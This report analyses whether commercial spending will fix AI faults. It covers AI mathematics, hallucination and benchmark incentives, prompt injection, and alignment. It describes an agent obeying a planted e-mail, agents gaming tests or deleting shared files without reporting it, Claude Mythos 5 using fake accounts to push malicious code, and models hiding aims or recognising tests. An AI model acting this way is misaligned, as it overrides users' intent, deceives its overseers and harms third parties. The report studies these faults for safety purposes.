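Mathematics is the strongest recent case for spending. By mid-2025, AI systems had matched the world's best high school students at the International Mathematical Olympiad. By late 2026, according to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), they had become superhuman at solving open problems. djbinder sees no precedent for this in the history of science.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reviews the largest batch of results, which came from OpenAI in October. OpenAI's model had attempted about 4,000 problems and produced results on 372 of them, or 9 percent. It solved 63 percent of these completely and special cases of another 27 percent. The count of attempts includes the failures, so it is more informative than a list of successes. The results cover 90 of the 500 problems that AI systems rank as the top open problems in mathematics.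 One paper concerned the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The model ruled out zeros in a quarter of the region where they might have been. Six weeks later, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal models, proved the whole hypothesis.

The results were also cheap once the model existed. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each took $100 to $1,000 of computing. If each of the 4,000 attempts cost that much, including the failures, the total was between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 per result. A few results took much more computing, and the estimate excludes the far larger cost of developing the model.

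Little of that larger sum was meant for mathematics. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis since 2000 without getting one. AI companies were spending on systems they could sell to businesses, and mathematics also benefited. The allocation premise can therefore be too strict, because enough general progress sometimes solves a problem that few people were paying to solve.

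But mathematics is unusually well suited to this, because a computer can check the answers. A mathematician can write a theorem and its proof in Lean, a formal language, and a program verifies every step. Leech and colleagues report that 42 percent of OpenAI's results came with a complete proof of this kind. Even a very capable model benefits from checking, since OpenAI withdrew three of the results and repaired 14 others.

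A reliable check lets a company turn money into answers. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem in one attempt out of 100. If the company pays for 300 attempts, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent, and the checker picks it out. If the checker makes mistakes, the share of accepted answers that are right is:

p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of attempts that are right, and f is the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts.

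| Right answers per attempt | Checker accepts no wrong answers | Accepts 1% of wrong answers | Accepts 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 92% | 53% |
| 1% | 100% | 50% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 9% | 1% |

More attempts at a problem produce more right answers and more wrong ones in the same proportion. The harder the problem is, the better the checker has to be at telling them apart. This is also why drug companies gain so little from screening more compounds with a poor laboratory test.

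Someone still has to state the problem exactly. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes how the mathematician Thomas Bloom collected problems left by Paul Erdős and, where Erdős had been unclear, worked out the most sensible version. This step is much harder in most other work. Kruer (2026), in *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes*, calls pure mathematics the best possible case for AI because a theorem is already a precise specification that experts have examined for decades. By contrast, Kruer estimates anecdotally that a typical processor design project has about three engineers who specify and test for every one who designs.

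Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended research on AI, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. This was one early test, and they plan to repeat it with better models.

Other evidence suggests that AI is getting better at open-ended work too. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that staff at their research institute, Epoch AI, do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best two models met 65 percent of the grading criteria on average, whereas AI had failed every task in a colleague's earlier, smaller trial. Work that meets two thirds of the criteria may still be unusable, but the models are clearly improving.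 They may just be improving faster on work that a machine can grade.

Solving a problem in mathematics also doesn't necessarily benefit the public. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results, though he expects some once people understand the ideas behind them.

### Conditions that favour spending

Four conditions are common among the successes and often missing from the failures.

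- People can check each attempt quickly and trust the result.
- A working version already exists, so that researchers can improve it step by step.
- Gains accumulate. As djbinder points out, a theorem stays proved, and a repaired design flaw in an aircraft likewise stays repaired. A reading teacher starts again with new children every year.
- Somebody will pay for partial progress, as satellite builders did for expensive solar cells.

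| Problem | Quick, trusted check | Working version to improve | Gains accumulate | Buyers for partial progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar cells | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Airline safety | Yes, but often only after a crash | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mathematics with AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the same models in other work |
| Robotaxis | No, it takes millions of miles | Yes | Yes | Few |
| Alzheimer's drugs | No, trials take years | Not until the 2020s | Partly | Few |
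| Teaching reading | Disputed | Partly | Partly | Yes |

The table covers cases whose outcomes are already known, and someone filling it in for solar cells in 1960 might have marked fewer conditions as met. Nor are the conditions strictly necessary, since robotaxis lacked two of them and still arrived because a few very rich companies were willing to wait. Missing conditions seem to make progress slower and more expensive, and to leave more of the companies with nothing to show for their money.

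Money can sometimes supply a condition that a problem lacks, such as a good way to test solutions. Academics and volunteers spent years translating ordinary mathematics into Lean before AI systems were good enough to make much use of it. Epoch AI has collected unsolved problems and written programs to check any proposed solution. One problem is to find a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s with a special property, which a computer can confirm in moments however long the search takes. Where no good test exists, spending a little to build one may help more than spending a lot on further attempts. Drug companies' neglect of better disease models suggests that the market won't always pay for such tests.

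## Language models: invented answers and planted instructions

Few customers want a model that hallucinates, though they might enjoy one that flatters them. A law firm that cites an invented court case looks foolish and may be fined, so it will prefer a model that makes fewer mistakes. Customers also dislike prompt injection, in which a model treats text it reads, such as an e-mail or a web page, as a command. An assistant that follows instructions in strangers' e-mails is hard to sell. The incentive premise is therefore about as strong for these two faults as for any fault in an AI system.

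### The forecast of April 2024

At a conference in London, Raza Habib forecast that hallucinations would be fixed "within a year", and Royle reported the view that they were "obviously solvable". Habib was optimistic because models are well calibrated before the last stages of training. "So the knowledge is kind of there already," he said.

The panel also discussed an Air Canada chatbot that wrongly told a customer he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his tickets. The airline had to compensate him. The case shows that a false answer can cost a company money, but it is not evidence about language models, since Air Canada said the chatbot predated generative AI.

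Habib's year ended in April 2025. The next month, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked a leading model from the Chinese company DeepSeek for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025).

### What pretraining makes unavoidable

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. In post-training, developers adjust it to be more useful and truthful. Kalai and colleagues proved that pretraining leads to false statements even if everything in the training text is true.

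Their proof relies on the fact that producing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half plausible falsehoods picked at random. A pretrained model can sort the pile if one labels a statement "true" whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. The model's own false statements are then tied to its sorting mistakes:

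share of its statements that are false ≥ 2 × share of the pile it sorts wrongly − (number of true statements / number of false ones) − mismatch

If the model can only sort the pile at random, it gets half of it wrong, and nearly all its statements on the subject will be false. The first correction is small when there are many possible wrong answers, as with a birthday, which has 364 wrong dates and one right one. The mismatch is the difference between the total probability of the statements labelled "true" under the model and their total probability in the real text. Pretraining keeps the mismatch small, because a model with a large one could improve its training score just by rescaling its probabilities.

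The model is bad at telling true statements from false ones when the facts follow no pattern. A person's birthday can't be worked out from their name, so the model must have seen it in the training text. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate after pretraining should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in that text. If 20 percent of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

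This builds on a method of Alan Turing's for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species she has seen only once, there is about a one in five chance that the next bird will be a species new to her. Similarly, if many facts appear only once in the training text, many others probably don't appear at all. Buying more text helps, but there will always be obscure facts that hardly anyone has written down.

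Other mistakes disappear as models improve. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. General spending on better models can fix this kind of error even if nobody works on hallucination.

The proof applies only to models straight after pretraining. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system built from a database and a calculator would never hallucinate if it answered "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would be nearly useless, though. The difficulty is getting a model to answer "I don't know" when it would otherwise be wrong, while still answering every question it can get right. Data on OpenAI's GPT-4 support Habib's reason for optimism. After pretraining, the model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, but the match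 was worse after OpenAI trained it further.

### Why models guess

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. A model that guesses 365 people's birthdays at random will get about one right and 364 wrong, and will score about one point more than a model that answers "I don't know" every time.

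A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a mistake costs k points, the expected score of a guess is:

p − (1 − p) × k

Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence level t, stating it in the question, and setting the penalty for a wrong answer at k = t / (1 − t). A guess then has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only if p, the probability that the guess is correct, is greater than t.

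| Chance of being right | No penalty | Lose 1 point (t = 50%) | Lose 3 points (t = 75%) | Lose 9 points (t = 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Without a penalty, every guess is worth making. With a penalty of 9 points, only the guess with a 95 percent chance is.

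Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave some, but might still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer containing invented details. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same criticism and adds that training can also teach a model to make up details if it rewards long and confident answers. Training on users' approval can make a model sycophantic in much the same way.

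Kalai and colleagues think that special tests for hallucination will do little as long as the main benchmarks reward guessing. Letting a model search the web does not remove the incentive either, since a guess still scores better than admitting uncertainty when the search finds nothing.

Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, and they put much of the blame for hallucination on benchmarks that the whole industry uses. A company can still penalise wrong answers in its own training, but its model may then look worse than its rivals' in published comparisons. Customers want accurate answers, but if they choose a model by scores that don't penalise false ones, the incentive to reduce hallucination is weaker than it first seems.

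### Guessing rates in autumn 2026

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs a test that does penalise guessing. It asks 3,000 difficult questions about subjects such as law, health, business and software, and the model can't look anything up. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as:

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

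Artificial Analysis measures roughly how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. In autumn 2026 the rate was 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, both at their highest effort settings, and 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

The hallucination rate leaves out the questions a model gets right, so a rate of 59 percent does not mean that 59 percent of the model's answers are false. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy of any model, at 79 percent, and the best net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, at 67. It must therefore have answered about 12 percent of the questions wrongly and left about 9 percent without a full answer, which implies a hallucination rate of about 57 percent.

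A model can also get a low rate by answering few questions correctly and declining to answer nearly all the rest. In September 2026 the lowest rate that Artificial Analysis listed, 1 percent, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. Suppose such a model answers 100 questions out of 1,000 correctly and gives false answers to 1 percent of the rest. It makes nine false statements and leaves 891 questions unanswered. Fable 5.2 would make about 120 false statements and answer 790 questions correctly. Most people who can check the answers would prefer Fable.

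The measure also rewards excessive caution, because declining a question lowers the rate even if the model would have answered correctly. Since the questions are hard and the model has no access to search, the rate is weak evidence of how often the model makes things up in everyday use. Artificial Analysis tests some of this separately. In its version of a legal benchmark from the company Harvey, a document with a serious hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement.

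Guessing rates range from 4 to 59 percent among companies with similar methods and budgets. This suggests that the rates depend on companies' choices about when a model should answer, as well as on technical limits. Rates can also vary within a single model. Gemini 4 Carbon guessed 4 percent of the time at medium effort and 11 percent at high effort.

When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, it noted that an attempt that might fail can be worthwhile in programming, but that a model should never make up facts. A programmer can check a guess by running the code, but a patient has no safe way to test a made-up dose. A company that sells one model to both has to compromise on how often the model guesses. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertised better results on demanding tasks at lower cost, and a model that often declines to try would be harder to sell that way.

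Companies now have some reason to reduce guessing even if they care only about their public scores. Accuracy on this test makes up 10 percent of the Artificial Analysis index of overall intelligence, and avoiding hallucination makes up 5 percent. If OpenAI cut GPT-6.2 Astra's hallucination rate from 59 to 4 percent, the model would gain about 2.75 points on an index where one point separated Gemini 4 Carbon from Claude Opus 5.5. Its accuracy would have to fall by 27.5 percentage points to cancel that gain.

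OpenAI may have decided that other benchmarks and customers matter more, or it may be hard to train Astra to decline these questions without making it decline too often elsewhere. Outsiders can't tell which. Some technical limit remains in either case, because a model that can't reliably predict whether its answer is right will sometimes guess wrongly or withhold a correct answer.

### Improvement since 2025

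Models have improved a lot on the same kind of test, where a net score of zero means as many wrong answers as right ones. In November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The best score rose from 13 then to 33 by the spring of 2026, as Artificial Analysis reported, and to 44 by September.

That October, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Fable 5.2 still scored 67 on the new version, so the rise from 44 to 67 probably understates the progress.

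Individual companies have also reduced guessing quickly. Google's rate fell by 38 percentage points between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's rate fell from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra while accuracy rose by 4 points, so the improvement did not come only from declining more questions. The later figure of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from the revised questions, so it doesn't show that OpenAI's models got worse.

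OpenAI reported much lower hallucination rates on its own test, falling from 12.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 4.2 percent for GPT-6 Astra. That reduction of nearly two thirds is a little less than half a nine in Karpathy's march of nines.

*OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reported that on launch day OpenAI's announcement first gave the rates as 12.2 and 4.2 percent, then as 9.4 and 2 percent, and later returned to the original figures. OpenAI said it had corrected the numbers to reflect its best estimates. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, complained that the model's technical documentation did not even state how many questions the test contained.

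The independent test confirms that GPT-6 Astra hallucinates less than its predecessor, but it can't confirm the 4.2 percent rate because the two tests use different questions. A customer could therefore read that the model hallucinates 4 percent or 51 percent of the time, and both figures could be correct. This makes it harder for customers to reward the more truthful model.

Habib was right that developers could teach models to admit ignorance, but wrong about how soon. Whether hallucination is now solved depends on what the model is used for. A model that gets 12 in 100 hard questions wrong may be good enough for someone who wants ideas and will check them, but a lawyer still has to look up every case it cites.

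### Text that a model mistakes for a command

Prompt injection matters most for agents, AI systems that take actions such as sending e-mails or buying things. In one of OpenAI's tests, a user asked an agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent found a malicious e-mail in the inbox and followed the instructions in it instead, sending a resignation letter to the user's chief executive.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explained the cause in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025, and compared the fault to an older one in databases. Websites used to mix what visitors typed into the commands they sent to a database, so a visitor could type something that the database would carry out as a command. Programmers learned to send the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats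 the text as a command.

A language model has no such separation. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a web page as one sequence of tokens (small pieces of text) and predicts what comes next. Developers can label the web page as untrusted or train the model to give it less weight. These measures make the model less likely to follow instructions planted in the page, but can't guarantee that it won't.

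David C concluded that there may never be a complete fix for prompt injection, and that designers should limit the damage a successful attack can do. He thinks a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. He also warned buyers about security products that claim to "stop" prompt injection.

Two weeks later, OpenAI said much the same in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), writing that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and comparing it to online scams. The admission is more credible because OpenAI was selling the browser agent that the article described and had good reason to reassure customers. The company was still optimistic about steadily reducing the risk.

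OpenAI's main method against planted instructions is to train one model to search for attacks on its agent and then train the agent to resist them. The attacking model found strategies that neither OpenAI's human testers nor outside reports had described. OpenAI expects the attacking model to improve as its other models do, so some of the company's general spending also helps with this problem.

OpenAI did not say how often attacks succeeded before or after this work. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that attacks on its own browser agent succeeded 23.6 percent of the time without its new safeguards and 11.2 percent with them. That November, it reported a rate of about 1 percent in a different test, for the agent with Claude Opus 4.5, and said this was still a meaningful risk. Both results are now more than a year old.

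A low average failure rate is less reassuring for planted instructions than for hallucination, because attackers look for whatever still works. If an attack succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, someone who sends it to a million agents still succeeds about 1,000 times. Attackers can also change their methods after a company improves its defences, so a rate measured against last year's attacks may be too low.

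David C favours a design that would remove much of the danger. While a model is reading someone's text, it would have only the powers one would give to that person. An assistant reading a stranger's e-mail, for example, could not open private files or send money. But the proposal's author acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents", according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site.

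A company could therefore make its agent much safer by making it less useful, just as it could stop hallucinations by having its model decline nearly every question. Customers want the fault fixed, but they also want an assistant that can handle their e-mail. OpenAI has its agent ask for confirmation before actions like buying something or sending an e-mail. It also advises users to give narrow instructions and stay logged out of websites when they can. This leaves some of the work of preventing attacks to the customer.

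Programmers had a real fix for the database fault, but safer methods became the default only after a decade of break-ins and leaks. Security researchers described the fault in the 1990s, yet attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on databases and few had protected them. David C fears that companies will repeat this pattern by building language models into most of their software before they have learned to limit the damage.

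### Steady improvement or a new approach

Optimists can point out that guessing fell within a single year through better versions of the same kind of model. Models have become much more accurate and better at declining questions they can't answer since 2024, when Marcus wrote, fairly at the time, that reliability was "still a dream" after tens of billions of dollars of investment.

The technology writer Robert X. Cringely argues that making models larger will never eliminate hallucination, or will do so only at enormous expense. He blames *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for persuading investors that the problem would go away by itself as models grew. The essay is mainly about what powerful AI could do for health and prosperity. Cringely proposes instead that one part of a system write the answer and another look up and verify the facts before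 the user sees the answer.

Cringely cofounded 2Brains, a company that built such a system. He says that it runs cheaply on ordinary processors and produces no made-up facts "in the verified case", but he does not say how many questions it answers. Without that figure, the claim about made-up facts is weak, because a system can easily avoid false answers if it may decline most questions, as Kalai and colleagues' example of a database and a calculator shows.

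The large AI companies have the opposite interest. They are raising and spending huge sums on bigger models, and would like investors to believe that these models will also be more truthful. Forlini noted that OpenAI might sell shares to the public in 2027. Independent tests are a better guide than either side's claims. So far they suggest that hallucination is steadily decreasing, but they don't show that this will continue until nobody needs to check the answers.

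The case for a new approach is stronger for prompt injection, because the best current defences only make a model less likely to follow planted instructions. A new approach could keep the same kind of model and add ordinary software around it to restrict what it can do, as in a design that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. Training may be enough for an agent that summarises news articles, where a successful attack does little harm. An agent that can move money also needs firm limits, and companies that sell such agents will have to persuade customers to accept those limits.

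## Alignment problems left to the market

Customers can complain when an AI assistant invents a court case or obeys a stranger's e-mail. Other alignment problems may never be noticed by customers, or may mainly harm people who aren't customers. Wrongly inferring from spending that a problem will be solved matters most here, because some of these problems could do far more damage than a wrong answer from an assistant.

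### The commercial case

In his March 2023 post *Want to win the AGI race?*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that alignment could become the "binding constraint" on selling very powerful AI. He doubted that anyone would let a company deploy a system with a 10 percent chance of destroying humanity, or that businesses would use a model whose developer couldn't stop it from breaking the law.

Aschenbrenner compared the public's likely reaction to powerful AI with its reaction to COVID-19. In February 2020 most people seemed unconcerned, and a few weeks later America was in lockdown. He expected the response to AI to be just as clumsy, but strong enough to block a system whose safety was in doubt.

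His argument works even if such a reaction is uncertain. Suppose the right to sell a system is worth $200 billion, and there is a 50 percent chance that governments or customers will refuse it without convincing evidence of safety. That evidence is then worth up to $100 billion to the company, about ninety times the yearly spending on AI safety research estimated earlier.

The history of training on human feedback supports him. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the modern form of the method in 2017, partly as alignment research. They taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to define in code, by showing people pairs of short clips and asking which looked more like a backflip. This took about 900 comparisons. Five years later OpenAI used the method to build ChatGPT, which reached an estimated 100 million users in about two months. Alignment research had helped create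 a very successful product, and OpenAI's main competitors adopted similar training.

The 2017 research also revealed a weakness of the method. When people judged whether a simulated robot hand was grasping an object, the hand learned to move between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers noticed and added lines to the picture that made depth easier to judge. But the training rewarded the hand for what people thought they saw, and they might have missed a less obvious trick.

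### Faults that block a sale

A commenter on Aschenbrenner's post replied that markets reward companies only for fixing faults that block a sale. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot insulted and threatened users, and within days Microsoft limited conversations to five turns. The commenter expected companies to spend a lot on preventing such embarrassments, but much less on preventing models from deceiving their developers. The commenter also worried that methods for removing visible bad behaviour would stop working on more powerful models. A company that had fixed everything required for a release might then wrongly conclude that its system was safe.

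Another commenter defended Aschenbrenner by pointing out that he relied on governments and the public as well as customers. Regulators can demand better tests than customers would run. This is a good reply, but the outcome then depends on the quality of those tests. In the example above, the company earns its $100 billion by convincing people. If a real solution costs $20 billion and a persuasive but misleading set of tests costs $1 billion, the misleading tests are more profitable unless somebody can tell the difference.

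Customers may also be content with a system that only appears to work. Suppose a company uses an AI system to keep its accounts, and the reports satisfy the auditors and the board. The managers have little reason to replace the system, even if it hides losses. They might prefer it to a more honest one that keeps reporting problems.

AI companies sometimes do more than their customers demand. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Dario Amodei's list of safety measures that he says cost Anthropic a lot commercially. They include strict limits on help with biology and support for SB 53, a California law on AI safety. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of the company, agrees that these measures were expensive. If so, they are evidence that Anthropic's leaders care about safety for its own sake, not that profit drives alignment, and a company with different leaders might not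 have taken them.

### Five problems and five premises

Alignment includes several problems, and the market is much better suited to solving some than others. The table below gives rough judgements of how well each premise of the argument from spending holds for five of them.

| Problem | Incentive | Allocation | Tractability | Detection | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Strong: users notice failures and can switch | Strong: this is ordinary product work | Strong: models keep improving | Good: most failures are visible | Good: users can usually repair the damage |
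| Cheating on tasks | Moderate: customers object only to cheats they find | Moderate: developers now train against it | Promising: some new models cheat far less | Very weak: a good cheat looks like success | Uncertain: cheats may get subtler as models improve |
| Hidden aims | Weak until something goes wrong | Weak: the research wins few sales | Unknown | Very weak: the model may behave well in every test | Poor: the first clear failure could be a disaster |
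| Supervising work that people cannot check | Moderate: buyers may settle for work that looks right | Moderate: companies need it for their own training | Unknown: early results are partial | Weak: nobody has the right answer to compare | Poor if models improve faster than supervision |
| Harm from many systems interacting | Weak: outsiders bear much of the harm | Weak: no single company is responsible | Partial: ordinary security measures help | Weak: each system can pass its own tests | Uncertain: harm may start small but spread fast |

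The market is best at getting AIs to follow instructions. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. In 43 percent of them, the agent was overeager, for example by doing more than the user had asked, and in 17 percent it did something destructive. About 79 percent of the reported incidents did little or no lasting damage, while 3.4 percent did severe or irreversible harm.

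Nobody has verified these reports, and we can't calculate a failure rate from them without knowing how many tasks the agents did. But they show that users notice such faults and complain about them in public, which gives developers a reason to fix them and examples to learn from. Only 6 percent of the complaints concerned cheating, but controlled tests suggest that users often fail to notice it, so agents may cheat more often than the complaints indicate.

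### Cheating on tasks

Researchers say an AI system is "reward hacking" when it finds a way to get a high score without doing the task properly. For instance, a programming agent that has to make code pass its tests might change the tests instead.

The security startup Gray Swan began publishing a comparison of how often models cheat on December 1, 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the average share of runs in which an agent cheated across 25 scenarios, and covers 20 models. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and did not report it, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Some of the results are:

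| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The figures are imprecise, and the true rate for Claude Opus 5.5 could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would also average 0.8 percent, so a low score doesn't rule out a serious weakness in one kind of work. Still, the differences between the best and worst models are far too large to be chance. They suggest that developers can greatly reduce cheating with current methods, at least the kind that testers can recognise.

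Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, but it says it pays for the public ones itself. Before its tracker existed, buyers had little independent information about which models cheat, so they could hardly reward the ones that cheat less. If buyers start using such comparisons, the incentive premise will become stronger.

Training for a high score can teach a model to look successful without doing the task properly. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, an automatic checker scores each attempt, and training makes the behavior in high-scoring attempts more likely. If the checker gives cheating a high score, training reinforces the cheating. This may not matter on easy tasks, where honest work also scores well, but on a hard task cheating may be the easiest way to score at all.

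Penalising cheats helps, but can make the remaining ones harder to find. Suppose a task is so hard that honest work succeeds 20 percent of the time. A crude cheat and a subtle one both always fool the automatic checker. The company then adds a reviewer who catches 90 percent of crude cheats and 10 percent of subtle ones. An accepted answer earns 1 point, an honest failure earns nothing, and a cheat that the reviewer catches loses 1 point. The average scores are:

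| Behaviour | Checker only | Checker and reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Crude cheat | 1.0 | −0.8 |
| Subtle cheat | 1.0 | 0.8 |

With the reviewer in place, crude cheating scores no better than honest work, but subtle cheating still scores four times as much. If the model switches from crude cheats to subtle ones, the reviewer will find cheating in 10 percent of runs instead of 90. The company will see a ninefold drop in detected cheating, although the model cheats as often as before. The detection premise is weakest here, because training that removes a visible fault can select for a hidden one.

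The fall in Gray Swan's measured cheating rate, from 14.1 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1 percent for Opus 5.5, is decent evidence of at least some real progress. Gray Swan's researchers write their own scenarios and keep them private, so developers can't train models on the exact tasks. But Gray Swan can count only the cheats it detects.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on cybersecurity tasks without prompting them to cheat, and used another AI model to search their reasoning and actions for forbidden shortcuts. This monitor may miss some cheats, so AISI treats the cheating rates it found as lower limits. NIST, the American standards agency, also warns that its search of agents' test records may have missed some cases of cheating.

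All five leading models in AISI's tests cheated, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When AISI asked them afterwards, they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. One of the models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, raised concerns about a forbidden action but carried it out anyway, The Decoder reported. AISI also warned that more capable models could find cheats that are more harmful and harder to detect.

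A cheating agent wastes its user's money, but it may also start to misbehave in more important matters. Faisal reports that in Anthropic research from August 2026, models that learned to cheat during training went on to show more serious misalignment. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies publish results from alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests.

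### Hidden aims

A model has a hidden aim if it pursues a goal its developers did not intend but behaves as they want whenever it might be observed. No customer would knowingly buy such a model, but nobody would have a reason to complain until it acted on the aim.

Good behaviour in tests is weak evidence if the model can recognise a test. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5 percent chance that its model has a dangerous hidden aim. A harmless model passes the developer's tests 99 percent of the time. If a model with a hidden aim can't recognise the tests and passes only 20 percent of the time, a pass lowers the chance of a hidden aim to about 1.1 percent. If it usually recognises them and passes 90 percent of the time, the chance is still about 4.6 percent:

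(0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.99) ≈ 0.046

Spending more on similar tests would help little in the second case, because a model that recognises one test will probably recognise the next.

Developers and outside testers already disagree about how to interpret good behaviour. In 2026 AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without the safeguards Anthropic puts on models for general release. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about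 whether this was because of better training or because the models detected that they were being tested.

Researchers can sometimes find a model's hidden aim without waiting for the model to act on it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in how its training scored answers, and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong. Three found the aim by examining the model's internal workings and training data. The fourth could only talk to the model, much as a customer would, and failed. However, the researchers had planted this aim, and one that arose unintentionally might be harder to find.

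### METR's review of Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains one of the most detailed published arguments that a company's models have no dangerous hidden aims. Anthropic argues there that its models are unlikely to be able to do much in secret, and that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely. It bases the second claim on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. It also argues that monitoring would probably limit the damage if it were wrong.

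Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the abilities and risks of AI models. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models low as of July 2026. They thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one, and gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training.

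Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing confidential examples, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They described their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions.

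This weakens the argument from spending. If limited capability keeps the risk low, the money that companies spend on making models more capable is steadily removing that protection, and safety research would have to replace it in time. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from "very low" to "low" in August, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

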